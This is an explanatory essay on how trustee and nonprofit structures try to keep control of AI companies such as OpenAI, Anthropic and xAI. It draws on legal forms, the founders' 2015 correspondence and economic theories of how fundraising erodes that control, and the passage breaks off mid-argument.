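# Trustee control of organisations that build advanced AI, and the pressure of fundraising

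## What trustee control is and which legal forms provide it

Under trustee control, people with no claim to an organisation's profits hold the final power over it and must use that power for a stated purpose. The trustees may be the board of a charity, the managers of a foundation that owns a business (common in Denmark), or a few people who hold special shares in trust.

Since 2015 some organisations that set out to build advanced AI have tried to put such trustees in charge. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in the US state of Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created a trust with the power to elect directors. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, sought a degree of independence from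 it. All three needed more money than donors were likely to give, and investors on that scale want returns and usually some say in how the company is run. How well trustees can resist that pressure depends partly on the powers they start with, which come from charity, trust and company law.

### The three conditions

An arrangement is trustee control in the strict sense only if it meets three conditions at once:

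- The people in charge have no share in the profits. A fixed fee for their time is compatible with this. Stock, options or a bonus tied to the company's value are not.
- They hold the final control rights, meaning above all the right to appoint and remove directors and to approve or block major changes, such as a merger or an amendment of the charter (the company's founding document).
- A legal duty ties them to a stated purpose.

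The second condition concerns only formal authority. A board may have a clear legal right to dismiss a chief executive but less authority in practice, because staff and funders can refuse to go along with the decision. The third condition can be met to varying degrees. A duty is weak if nobody can enforce it in court, and a purpose hardly binds the people in charge if they can rewrite it on their own. So for each legal form, it matters who can enforce the purpose and who can change it.

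### Control rights and cash-flow rights

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's profits, or on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Lawyers and economists call these control rights and cash-flow rights, and different people can hold them.

A company might have five directors, 1,000 ordinary shares and one special share. The ordinary shares receive every dividend and all the proceeds if the company is sold, and their holders elect two directors. The special share earns nothing, but its holder elects the other three directors, who form a majority and can replace the chief executive, turn down a merger or delay a product. Anthropic's trust holds a share class of this kind. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe its financial claim as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

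Business families have long held a larger share of a company's votes than of its equity, mostly for their own benefit. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) cites a sample of American companies with two classes of shares in which insiders held a median of 56.9 percent of the votes but 24 percent of the claims to cash flow. In Sweden, the Wallenberg family's holding company had about 95 percent of the votes in Electrolux, the appliance maker, with less than 7 percent of its equity.

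The authors' concern is what such a controller will do with the power. Let α be the controller's fraction of the cash-flow rights. The company can choose project X or project Y. Y has the higher total value V, but X gives the controller a larger private benefit B, for instance through deals with the controller's other businesses. The controller keeps all of B and only the fraction α of the rest, and so picks the worse project X whenever

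V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − α) / α) × (B(X) − B(Y)).

Suppose the extra private benefit is worth 3 percent of X's value. A controller with half the equity will then choose X over Y only if Y is worth less than 3 percent more than X. A controller with a tenth of the equity will choose X even if Y is worth almost 27 percent more.

Trustees have no financial stake, so for them α is zero. Bebchuk and colleagues were writing about controlling shareholders, not charities, but their reasoning still applies. A controller with no stake has no financial reason to consider shareholders' returns and weighs only the private benefits of control, which for a trustee might include prestige or easy relations with management. Having no stake removes the temptation to chase profit, but it doesn't give trustees a reason to govern well. That has to come from their duty to the organisation's purpose and from whoever can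 enforce that duty.

### The charity and its for-profit subsidiary

A US charity meets the first condition by law. It may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not hand the surplus to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. It also has no shareholders who could vote out its board, and the directors commonly choose their own successors.

Enforcement falls mainly to a public official. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general's office spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and obtained commitments before declaring that it had no objection.

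The system is weak because it depends so heavily on one office being willing to act. Fortune (2025) reported that former OpenAI employees and charities opposed to the restructuring petitioned the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. Suing would have been harder for them. When Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, sued OpenAI over its purpose, experts doubted that the case would hold up, partly because he might not have standing (the right to bring a claim), according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school.

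The directors of a nonprofit corporation can usually amend its charter themselves, so the main outside check is an objection from the attorney general. A charitable trust is harder to change. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows its purpose to be altered or eliminated only through a statutory consent procedure or by a court, which can redirect the trust if, for example, the purpose has become unlawful.

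The non-distribution constraint also prevents a charity from selling investors a share of its profits, so it has to rely on gifts, loans and its own earnings. The usual solution is a for-profit subsidiary, which issues shares to investors while the charity keeps control. OpenAI adopted this form, at first with a cap on what investors could earn.

How securely the charity keeps control depends on the kind of shares it owns. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, set out the options in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. The charity can own most of the ordinary shares, which puts it in charge "at least for a while". But if it owns 60 of 100 shares and the company sells 50 new ones to investors, its stake falls to 40 percent and it loses its majority. Dorff considered it more stable to give the charity a separate class of shares with extra votes, and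 better still a class with a defined right to elect most of the board. That right stays the same however many ordinary shares the company sells to raise money.

In this structure, the attorney general can influence the subsidiary through its parent charity. The charity's directors must serve its purpose, and the attorney general can enforce that duty. The subsidiary's directors may owe a different and looser duty, so the charity's purpose governs the business only as far as the parent uses its right to appoint and dismiss those directors. The subsidiary's charter and any agreements with investors determine who can take that right away.

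### The purpose trust

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, and its trustees manage property to achieve a purpose, which need not be charitable. The property can include a company's controlling shares. According to an Oregon State Bar report (2025) on the state's law of "stewardship trusts", these trusts attract business owners because the decision-makers do not benefit directly from higher profits, so they can consider the company's long-term health, its employees and other stakeholders.

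When a trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce it. Under the Delaware Code, the settlor (the person who creates the trust) may sue to enforce it or designate others to do so. In August 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* called such a person an "enforcer" and set out the role in more detail. The trust's terms can appoint an enforcer. If they do not, or if the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for trust and company disputes, can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" does not qualify. The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to sue.

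Unlike a charity, a purpose trust can leave the public with no representative, even if its mission is word for word the same. Whoever drafts the trust decides who may enforce it, and may choose people whose interests diverge from its purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the enforcers at Anthropic are the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They have clearer reasons to sue trustees who neglect the business than to sue trustees who neglect humanity.

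The 2025 act also made purpose trusts easier to change. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, the parties can modify a trust by written consent even though it has no beneficiaries, but every serving enforcer must consent or not object. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the benefit as saving time and court costs. The act covers trusts "whenever created", including older ones. A settlor who wants a durable purpose therefore has to write limits on amendment into the trust and pick enforcers who would refuse a bad change.

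When a trust holds shares in a company, its power depends on the company's charter as well as the trust's own terms. A share class that elects directors gives its holder an enforceable right to vote, but the purpose for which the vote is used comes entirely from the trust or charity that holds the shares. If the charter or a related agreement lets other shareholders cancel the class, the trustees keep their power only as long as those shareholders allow it, however strict the trust's terms are. In Anthropic's case, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

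### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a broader duty than those of an ordinary company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in the charter.

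The duty is undemanding, because a director's decision about the balance satisfies it if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the public as such, so a person whom the company's mission should have helped has no claim on that ground. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, and the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The statute does not require public reports or an outside certificate, though a charter may require them.

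Only shareholders with a large enough combined holding can sue to enforce the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which is $2 billion worth if investors value the company at $100 billion. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Listing the $100 billion company would therefore lower the threshold from $2 billion to $2 million. Many more investors could then bring a case, but they would still have an investor's reasons for suing.

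It has also become easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The section now in its place only bars nonprofit corporations from merging with a PBC. The open legal casebook H2O explains that an ordinary company becomes a PBC by amending its charter under the general rules. Because the statute no longer requires a special vote, a PBC can turn back in the same way.

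### Arrangements that resemble trustee control

| Arrangement | No share in the profits | Final control rights | Duty to a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board | Usually | No | Depends on its terms |
| Founder with super-voting shares | No | Yes | Not as a shareholder |
| PBC whose investors elect the board | No | Yes, with the investors | On the directors only, as a balance |
| Charity with the right to elect a subsidiary's board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
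| Purpose trust with shares that elect most directors | Yes | Yes, unless others can cancel the shares | Yes |

An advisory ethics board may have independent members and a serious mandate, but management can ignore its advice or dissolve it. Whether a body has control depends on what happens when it disagrees with management, and its name is a poor guide to that. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, sounds advisory, but commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice obtained give it a real, though narrow, control right, the power to halt the release of a model.

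Founder control comes closer to trustee control, because the founder can overrule the investors. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has a majority, with 100 of the 190 votes. A founder of good character might use that majority as a trustee would. But the founder gains when the share price rises, is not bound to serve a particular purpose, and can leave the shares to an heir or, if the charter allows it, sell them with the votes attached.

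PBC status is the easiest of the three to mistake for trustee control, because it puts a purpose into the charter. But it doesn't change who elects the directors. The case of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk started in 2023, shows how much that matters.

xAI incorporated in Nevada, whose version of the form is the benefit corporation. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, reported the choice as a step in the footsteps of OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's stated aim, as The Decoder quoted it, was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". That is almost word for word the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, so it committed xAI to little beyond what every Nevada benefit corporation must pursue.

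Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in several ways. The company must report every year and post the report on its website, if it has one. It must assess itself against a standard developed by an independent body, but no outsider has to carry out or check the assessment, contrary to The Decoder's account. A single director or a holder of 2 percent of a class of shares may sue to enforce the company's purpose.

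xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on filings with Nevada's secretary of state. The change drew so little notice that a year later Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had incorporated as public benefit corporations, but the state filings are better evidence of its status. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

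Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, ending the status takes a two-thirds vote of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. That is a high bar, but only shareholders could block the change. No official had to approve it, and members of the public, the supposed beneficiaries of the status, had no right to object. Because each class votes separately, the trustee of a purpose trust could have vetoed the change by holding the only share in a class.

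## The argument for placing advanced AI under a few trustees

The proposal to put advanced AI under a few trustees is older than OpenAI. On 24 June 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a plan for a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation. The email became public because Musk later sued Altman, whom he accuses of breaking promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (PBS News, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, 2026). It is Exhibit 2 to Musk's *Complaint* (2024) and Exhibit 5 in the trial that opened in April 2026 (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*). The full text is in Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives* on the forum LessWrong, while The Decoder's copy omits three of the names.

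### Altman's plan of June 2015

A month earlier, Altman had told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. It would therefore be good, he thought, if someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, got there first. His plan had these terms:

- The laboratory's mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people.
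- The foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world".
- Where it was not obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.
- Researchers would receive a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build".
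- Someone else would eventually run the team, and that person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board".
- Which work to open-source would be a matter for continuing discussion.

Musk replied, "Agree on all."

The plan comes close to trustee control in the strict sense, but it has some large gaps. Altman didn't explain how the five would vote, who would replace them or who could overrule them. He separated the researchers' pay from the laboratory's products but proposed no such rule for the five, who had made fortunes in technology companies that might gain or lose from the laboratory's work. The five would also judge what was good for the world, so the purpose would hardly restrain them.

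Over the autumn Altman narrowed the trustees' role. In October, as Field recounts, he proposed a "Safety Board" that would start with himself and Musk and act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he suggested a Delaware nonprofit whose three directors, Altman, Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, would elect two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk objected to the pay scheme, writing in an exchange later published by OpenAI (2024) that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He preferred an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

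### The announcement of December 2015

OpenAI (2015) left out most of this when it introduced itself to the public on 11 December. It described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and hoped to become an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. It named Altman and Musk as co-chairs but did not explain who would decide how to use the technology, or mention a second key. It now described a laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, rather than a foundation that owned the technology.

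The founders now spoke of distributing AI widely. Three days before the launch, Altman drafted a sentence saying that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", although in June he had proposed a committee of five. The two positions are consistent only if the small group controls the technology in order to distribute it, and the founders privately expected to withhold some of it. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, which warned that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Sutskever answered that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed. These messages, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, imply that someone at OpenAI would still have to decide what to withhold.

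*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's launch announcement on the day it was made, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible", without "safely". That word was the announcement's only explicit reference to safety, although the founders also warned that AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

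OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which Musk attached to the *Complaint*, settled more than the organisation's announcement did. It dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and provides for neither shares nor members. The board therefore had final authority, as Altman had intended in June, but the certificate contains no rule on dangerous releases and doesn't name the directors.

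### The argument in four premises

Neither Altman nor Musk set out a formal argument. Their plans make sense, though, only if four things are true:

1. Advanced AI could give whoever holds it exceptional power, or do exceptional harm.
2. People paid from its profits will sometimes choose wrongly at the decisive moment.
3. A few people without a financial stake will choose better.
4. Those people will still hold control when that moment comes.

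The argument depends on all four premises. For instance, if the technology is ordinary, ordinary company law is enough, and if trustees make no better decisions than investors, there is little reason to protect trustees from investors.

### Exceptional power or exceptional harm

The founders stated this belief often. In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as the *Complaint* quotes him. Others in the industry thought this fear was overblown. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called it "farfetched" and thought disasters from disease or violence were much more likely.

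The premise can hold even if the odds are quite uncertain, because it requires only that the danger be serious enough to justify unusual precautions. A better objection is that if many organisations reach similar capabilities at about the same time, none of them holds exceptional power, and a trustee who blocks one laboratory's product may only hand the market to another. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in March 2016 that many agents of about equal capability "could keep any one bad actor in check". On that view, wide distribution would provide much of the protection that Altman's plan had expected from trustees.

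Directing the use of a powerful technology also requires a different kind of authority from preventing harm. To prevent harm, trustees need a veto, such as the second key of October 2015. Under the June plan, they would also have directed how an enormously powerful technology was used, which is much more authority to entrust to five people.

### Whether profit distorts the decision

The argument against letting profit drive these decisions is that shareholders bear only part of the possible losses. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a system now, with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, which far exceeds the gain, so the release is bad for the world. But the shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That leaves them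 with an expected gain of $9 billion, so they could favour the release without being malicious or badly informed.

Defenders of ordinary companies reply that commerce and liability promote safety too. A company that harms its customers loses them and pays damages, and insurers may refuse to cover it. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the commercial part of this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A firm will keep up its quality as long as the future profits from returning customers exceed what it could gain by cheating them once, an incentive that a charity with guaranteed income would lack.

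This is a good reply for harms that are fairly common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for, but it weakens as the harm grows. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party unable to pay for all the damage it might cause has too little reason to take care. The shareholders in the example are in that position. The need for repeat custom also restrains a company less if a single release could bring a lasting lead over every competitor. So liability and reputation may well govern most decisions at an AI company better than trustees would. The argument for trustees concerns the rare decision that could cause more harm than the company could pay for, and there the premise looks sound.

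### Whether trustees would choose better

Trustees without a stake escape that distortion, but they can have others. OpenAI had no investors in its first months, yet its early correspondence shows that its leaders still felt pressure to compete with DeepMind. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his recruits, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", and wanted a significant result within six to nine months. A trustee who believes that the wrong laboratory might win can be as impatient as any shareholder, and may feel more justified in that impatience.

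Trustees may also lack technical expertise. None of the five people whom Altman named in June was an AI researcher, and a board that cannot judge a system's dangers for itself depends on the staff who built it. Musk's *Complaint* alleged that the directors who joined OpenAI in November 2023 lacked the expertise to determine whether the company had reached artificial general intelligence. Boards can hire advisers or appoint researchers, but a researcher from inside the organisation is somewhat less independent. The November 2015 plan appointed Sutskever, who was also about to become research director and would have had a vote on releasing his own team's work.

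People who select their colleagues tend to pick those who already agree with them, and a board formed this way can repeat its founders' mistakes for decades. Altman chose himself, Musk and three other wealthy technology founders as trustees, and under the November plan the first three directors would have chosen the rest. The usual reply is that someone has to make the first appointments, and that fixed terms and outside nominators can later bring in other views. Neither safeguard appears in Altman's June or November proposals.

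Even well-chosen trustees would lack a public mandate. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that philanthropic foundations exercise power over public matters but answer to neither customers nor voters. He still partly defends them, because this independence lets them back long-term experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. His defence suits a foundation that funds research into a neglected disease, since a government can later adopt the results or ignore them. It is harder to apply to a foundation that controls advanced AI, because everyone else would have to live with its decisions.

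Supporters of trustees can answer that a company's directors have no public mandate either, and that trustees need not displace the state. Altman promised in May 2015 that the laboratory would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI that ended in a "government project" and wrote "when: ??" for its date, according to emails OpenAI published. On this view, trustees would be caretakers until a legitimate authority took over. That role is easier to defend than deciding for the world indefinitely, but it requires a handover, which nobody had planned.

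The most serious objection is that a small group in control of such a technology would itself be dangerous. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. By this standard, the trustees' good character does not answer the objection. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned similarly during the founders' dispute over control in 2017, when they told Musk that it would be wrong to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", even though he had said that he did not want such control.

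A committee of five is safer than one man, since a would-be dictator has to win over at least two colleagues if a majority decides. But five is still very few, and the June plan had no court, electorate or other body to which the rest of the world could appeal. Altman's best answer is the comparison he made in May 2015: someone will build the technology anyway, so the alternative to trustees may be a chief executive or a company's largest shareholders. This is a reason to prefer trustees to those people, but not to give trustees unlimited discretion. These objections leave a fairly good case for letting trustees block a dangerous release under rules that outsiders can enforce, but a poor case for letting them decide alone how the world should use the technology.

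### Whether trustees would still hold control

The argument so far assumes that the trustees will be able to decide. Suppose they would choose rightly nine times in ten, and investors' appointees seven times in ten. If the trustees are certain to keep control, putting them in charge raises the chance of a good decision by 20 percentage points. If they have only a one-in-four chance of keeping it, and the investors' appointees decide the rest of the time, the gain falls to 5 points. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, that the trustees will keep control. Altman wrote nothing about that premise in June 2015. His plan offered a spare building and some Y Combinator equity, but didn't explain who would pay for the rest of the laboratory.

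When Altman proposed in October that Musk commit $100 million, Musk replied, as Field recounts, that they had to discuss governance, because he did not want to pay for a project that later went astray. That is a reasonable thing for a donor to want, and it shows that gifts, like investments, can carry conditions. In November Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion, since a smaller sum would sound "hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. By his own account in the *Complaint*, he contributed more than $44 million, which was most of OpenAI's funding in its first several years. When an organisation depends on one donor for most of its income, its board has reason to listen to him, whatever its certificate of incorporation says.

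Suppliers could ask for something too. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk non-binding draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's software and help promote its cloud service. The requests were modest, but within a year the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars.

If more capable systems cost more to build, an organisation will need outside money most urgently just as it approaches the decisions for which it appointed trustees. Its funders will therefore have the most leverage when the trustees have the most reason to refuse them. Trustees may be able to resist if they have other sources of money or if their powers are hard to remove. Altman's plan provided for neither, and the other three premises would not make up for this even if they were all true.

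## Why dependence on outside capital weakens trustees

Five theories, published between 1978 and 2017, help explain why trustees struggle to keep control of an organisation that must keep raising money. Two concern the supply of capital. A charity cannot sell shares, and investors who fear for their money ask for control. The other three explain how trustees can lose control even while they still have all their votes. None of the original works deals with AI companies, so each theory needs some adjustment to apply to them.

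### The nonprofit's lack of equity finance

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits exist because buyers cannot always check what they have paid for. Someone who gives money to feed the hungry abroad never sees whether the food arrives, and a company with shareholders could keep the money. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. The non-distribution constraint bars a nonprofit from paying its profits to the people who run it, so they have less to gain from cheating. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article by the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, describes Hansmann's account as the leading economic theory of nonprofits.

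The theory fits AI safety rather well, since outsiders can hardly tell how carefully a laboratory has tested a system. But the rule that makes a nonprofit trustworthy also limits it to gifts, loans and its own earnings. Gifts depend on the wealth and patience of donors, and a nonprofit has no earnings until it has something to sell. Lenders lose money if a venture fails but earn nothing extra if it succeeds, so they rarely lend to one that will probably fail.

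In a companion article, *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, Hansmann argued that the exemption is best understood as compensation for nonprofits' difficulty in raising capital. The exemption does little for an AI laboratory in its early years, when it has no profits to tax. Being unable to sell shares may delay a hospital's new wing by a few years, but if a laboratory is delayed that long, others may already have built what it was founded to build.

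This mechanism explains why a charity in a costly field will look for a for-profit subsidiary, but not why the charity should lose control of it. The charity could sell shares without votes, so whether it keeps control depends on what investors will accept.

### The trade of control for finance

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) studied a venture between an entrepreneur who has an idea but no wealth and an investor who has the money. The investor cares only about the monetary return, while the entrepreneur also cares about things that bring in no money. They sign their contract before they know which decisions will come up, so they cannot write down the right choice for every situation and can only agree on who will decide.

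If the entrepreneur decides, she may choose a course that she values but that earns less. The investor can pay her to change her mind, but these payments reduce his return, and if he expects too many of them he won't invest. If the investor decides, he may choose the more profitable course even when she loses more than he gains. She would pay him to choose differently, but she lacks the money, which is also why she needed an investor.

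The best arrangement may be to let control depend on circumstances. In Yerramilli's (2011) summary of this result, the investor should decide when the most profitable choice is also the efficient one, and the manager should decide otherwise. Ordinary debt works a little like this, because creditors take control only after a default. However, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that the result holds only under an additional condition.

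Trustees are in the entrepreneur's position. They have no money of their own, and they want the project to provide safety or some other public good. In principle they could leave ordinary business to the investors' directors and take over only when a system turns out to be dangerous. But the contract would need a trigger that a court could recognise, and danger is much harder to establish than a missed interest payment. The theory also has a gap when applied to AI, because "efficient" here means best for the two parties to the contract. A bargain that suits both can still be bad for everyone else, except to the extent that the trustees treat other people's interests as their own.

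### An invented project with two rounds of funding

Suppose a project needs 10 units of money. If the trustees can stop a profitable release, investors expect to recover 8, even if they receive all the profits. If the trustees cannot stop it, investors expect to recover 11. This difference could arise if investors believe there is a little over a one-in-four chance that the trustees will block the release and leave them with nothing.

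Suppose an organisation needs to raise 10, and investors who receive all the profits would get back 11 if the trustees had no power to stop a release, but 8 if they had full power to do so. Investors who want a return won't put in 10 to get back 8, and the trustees can't offer them a larger share because they already receive everything. The trustees could find a donor who gives the missing 2 and asks for nothing back, so that investors put in 8 and break even. Otherwise, the trustees must give up some of their power. If the loss to investors shrinks in proportion to the power given up, the trustees can keep at most a third of it, which reduces the return by 1 and leaves investors with the 10 they need. A third of the power might mean a right to delay a release for a few months, or to stop it only on grounds listed in the contract.

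Suppose the trustees find no donor and keep their third. The work goes well, and the next system needs 40. The first investors now also have a claim on the profits, so the second-round figures below show what is left for new investors.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed | 10 | 40 |
| Expected recovery with full stopping power | 8 | 30 |
| Expected recovery with no stopping power | 11 | 42 |
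| Gift needed to keep full power | 2 | 10 |
| Largest share of the power that trustees can keep without a gift | one third | one sixth |

Saving the trustees' power would now take a gift five times as large as in the first round. Even if the trustees kept only the third of their power that they still have, the new investors would be 2 short, so without a gift the trustees must give up half of that third.

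The last row shows the most that trustees can keep, and they may keep less because of the laboratory's existing commitments. In the first round, refusing the money meant only that a project would not start. By the second, the laboratory has employees, leases and computing contracts that it cannot cancel. If it owes 15 on those contracts and the round fails, it may go bankrupt, and whoever buys its assets may get its research. Trustees who fear that outcome may give up their last sixth, even though investors would have provided the money without it.

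The trustees have some bargaining power because the first investors also want a deal, since they will lose their 10 if the laboratory collapses. But a threat to refuse the money works only if the other side believes the trustees would rather see the laboratory fail than run it without the power to stop a release.

### Formal and real authority

So far the trustees have lost power by signing it away. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how people can also lose it without signing anything. In its model, a superior has the formal right to decide, but a subordinate who knows more can have the real authority, meaning control in practice. A superior who has not had time to study a question will usually approve what the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse.

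A simplified version of their model has two serious options, only one of which suits the trustees. Let E be the chance that the trustees work out for themselves which one that is, e the chance that management has found the option it prefers, and α the chance that management's favourite is also the right one for the trustees. The trustees get what they want with probability

E + (1 − E) × e × α.

Say that management finds its favourite 80 percent of the time and that this suits the trustees in 60 percent of cases. Trustees who can investigate half the decisions get the outcome they want 74 percent of the time. If they can investigate only one in ten, the figure falls to about 53 percent, although they have exactly the same votes as before. (In the full model management also works harder on its proposals when nobody is likely to overrule it, which these invented figures ignore.)

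Outside capital makes it harder for trustees to stay informed. It pays for more projects and staff, and Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many activities to oversee loses real authority over each of them. Urgency has a similar effect, since a superior investigates less when the product will soon be obsolete. Aghion and Tirole also mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it arrives, by which time they can do little except approve it. A part-time board that first hears of a new AI model shortly before its launch is in much the same position.

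Aghion and Tirole also found that a manager who shares in the profits gains real authority, partly because the superior has less reason to check on someone whose interests match her own. A profit share would be a poor reason for trustees to check less, because it brings the manager's interests closer to those of investors, and the trustees' purpose may require giving up profit.

The model also suggests a defence. If one of the options would do real damage, a badly informed superior can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that option out. This works when the subordinate has evidence that she can verify. Trustees who can't judge an AI system themselves could therefore insist, before consenting to its release, on test results that outsiders can check. The defence fails if the only evidence is the developers' own opinion.

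### Resource dependence

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model nobody threatens to leave, because no decision leaves the subordinate worse off than quitting would. They note that a variant with harsher decisions would allow for resignations, but they don't pursue it. Threats of that kind are central to Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organisation needs money, labour, equipment and customers that other people control, and those people can make demands. Pfeffer and Salancik's case studies dealt with government influence on Israeli managers and American defence contractors.

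On this theory, a supplier has more influence the more important its resource is, the freer it is to withhold that resource, and the harder the resource is to find elsewhere. The amount of money a supplier provides can therefore be a poor guide to its influence. Ten investors who each contribute a tenth of a laboratory's budget may have little influence if an eleventh is waiting to replace any of them. A company that rents the laboratory most of its computing power may have a lot of influence even if it owns no shares, because moving large training runs to another provider takes time and few providers have enough capacity. Staff fall in between, because a laboratory can replace one researcher but not most of them in a week.

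Pfeffer and Salancik also described how dependent organisations look for alternative suppliers, build up reserves, merge, or invite people with access to a scarce resource onto their boards. The last practice matters for trustee control because a board that chooses its own successors may appoint people whom investors and large companies trust, since the organisation needs those relationships. Each appointment may be sensible, and no investor has to buy a vote, yet after a few years the trustees may see the world much as the funders do.

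### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reached a similar worry from the side of the shareholders. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, started from the observation that many shareholders care about more than money. In their example, a company can make a profit of $100 without polluting, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. Clean production is better for society, since $150 minus $60 is only $90. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, will vote for clean production if

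100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6. Suppose most of the shareholders are as conscientious as that.

A bidder who cares only about money can still get control. Suppose the company is worth $100 as it stands. He offers $120 for it, with no conditions, and announces that if he wins a majority he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110. A small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, selling now gets her the $120 price instead of the $110 price. If it fails, she has still sold at the $120 price and can buy back at the $100 price. She and all the other shareholders therefore sell, and the bidder makes $30 by switching to dirty production.

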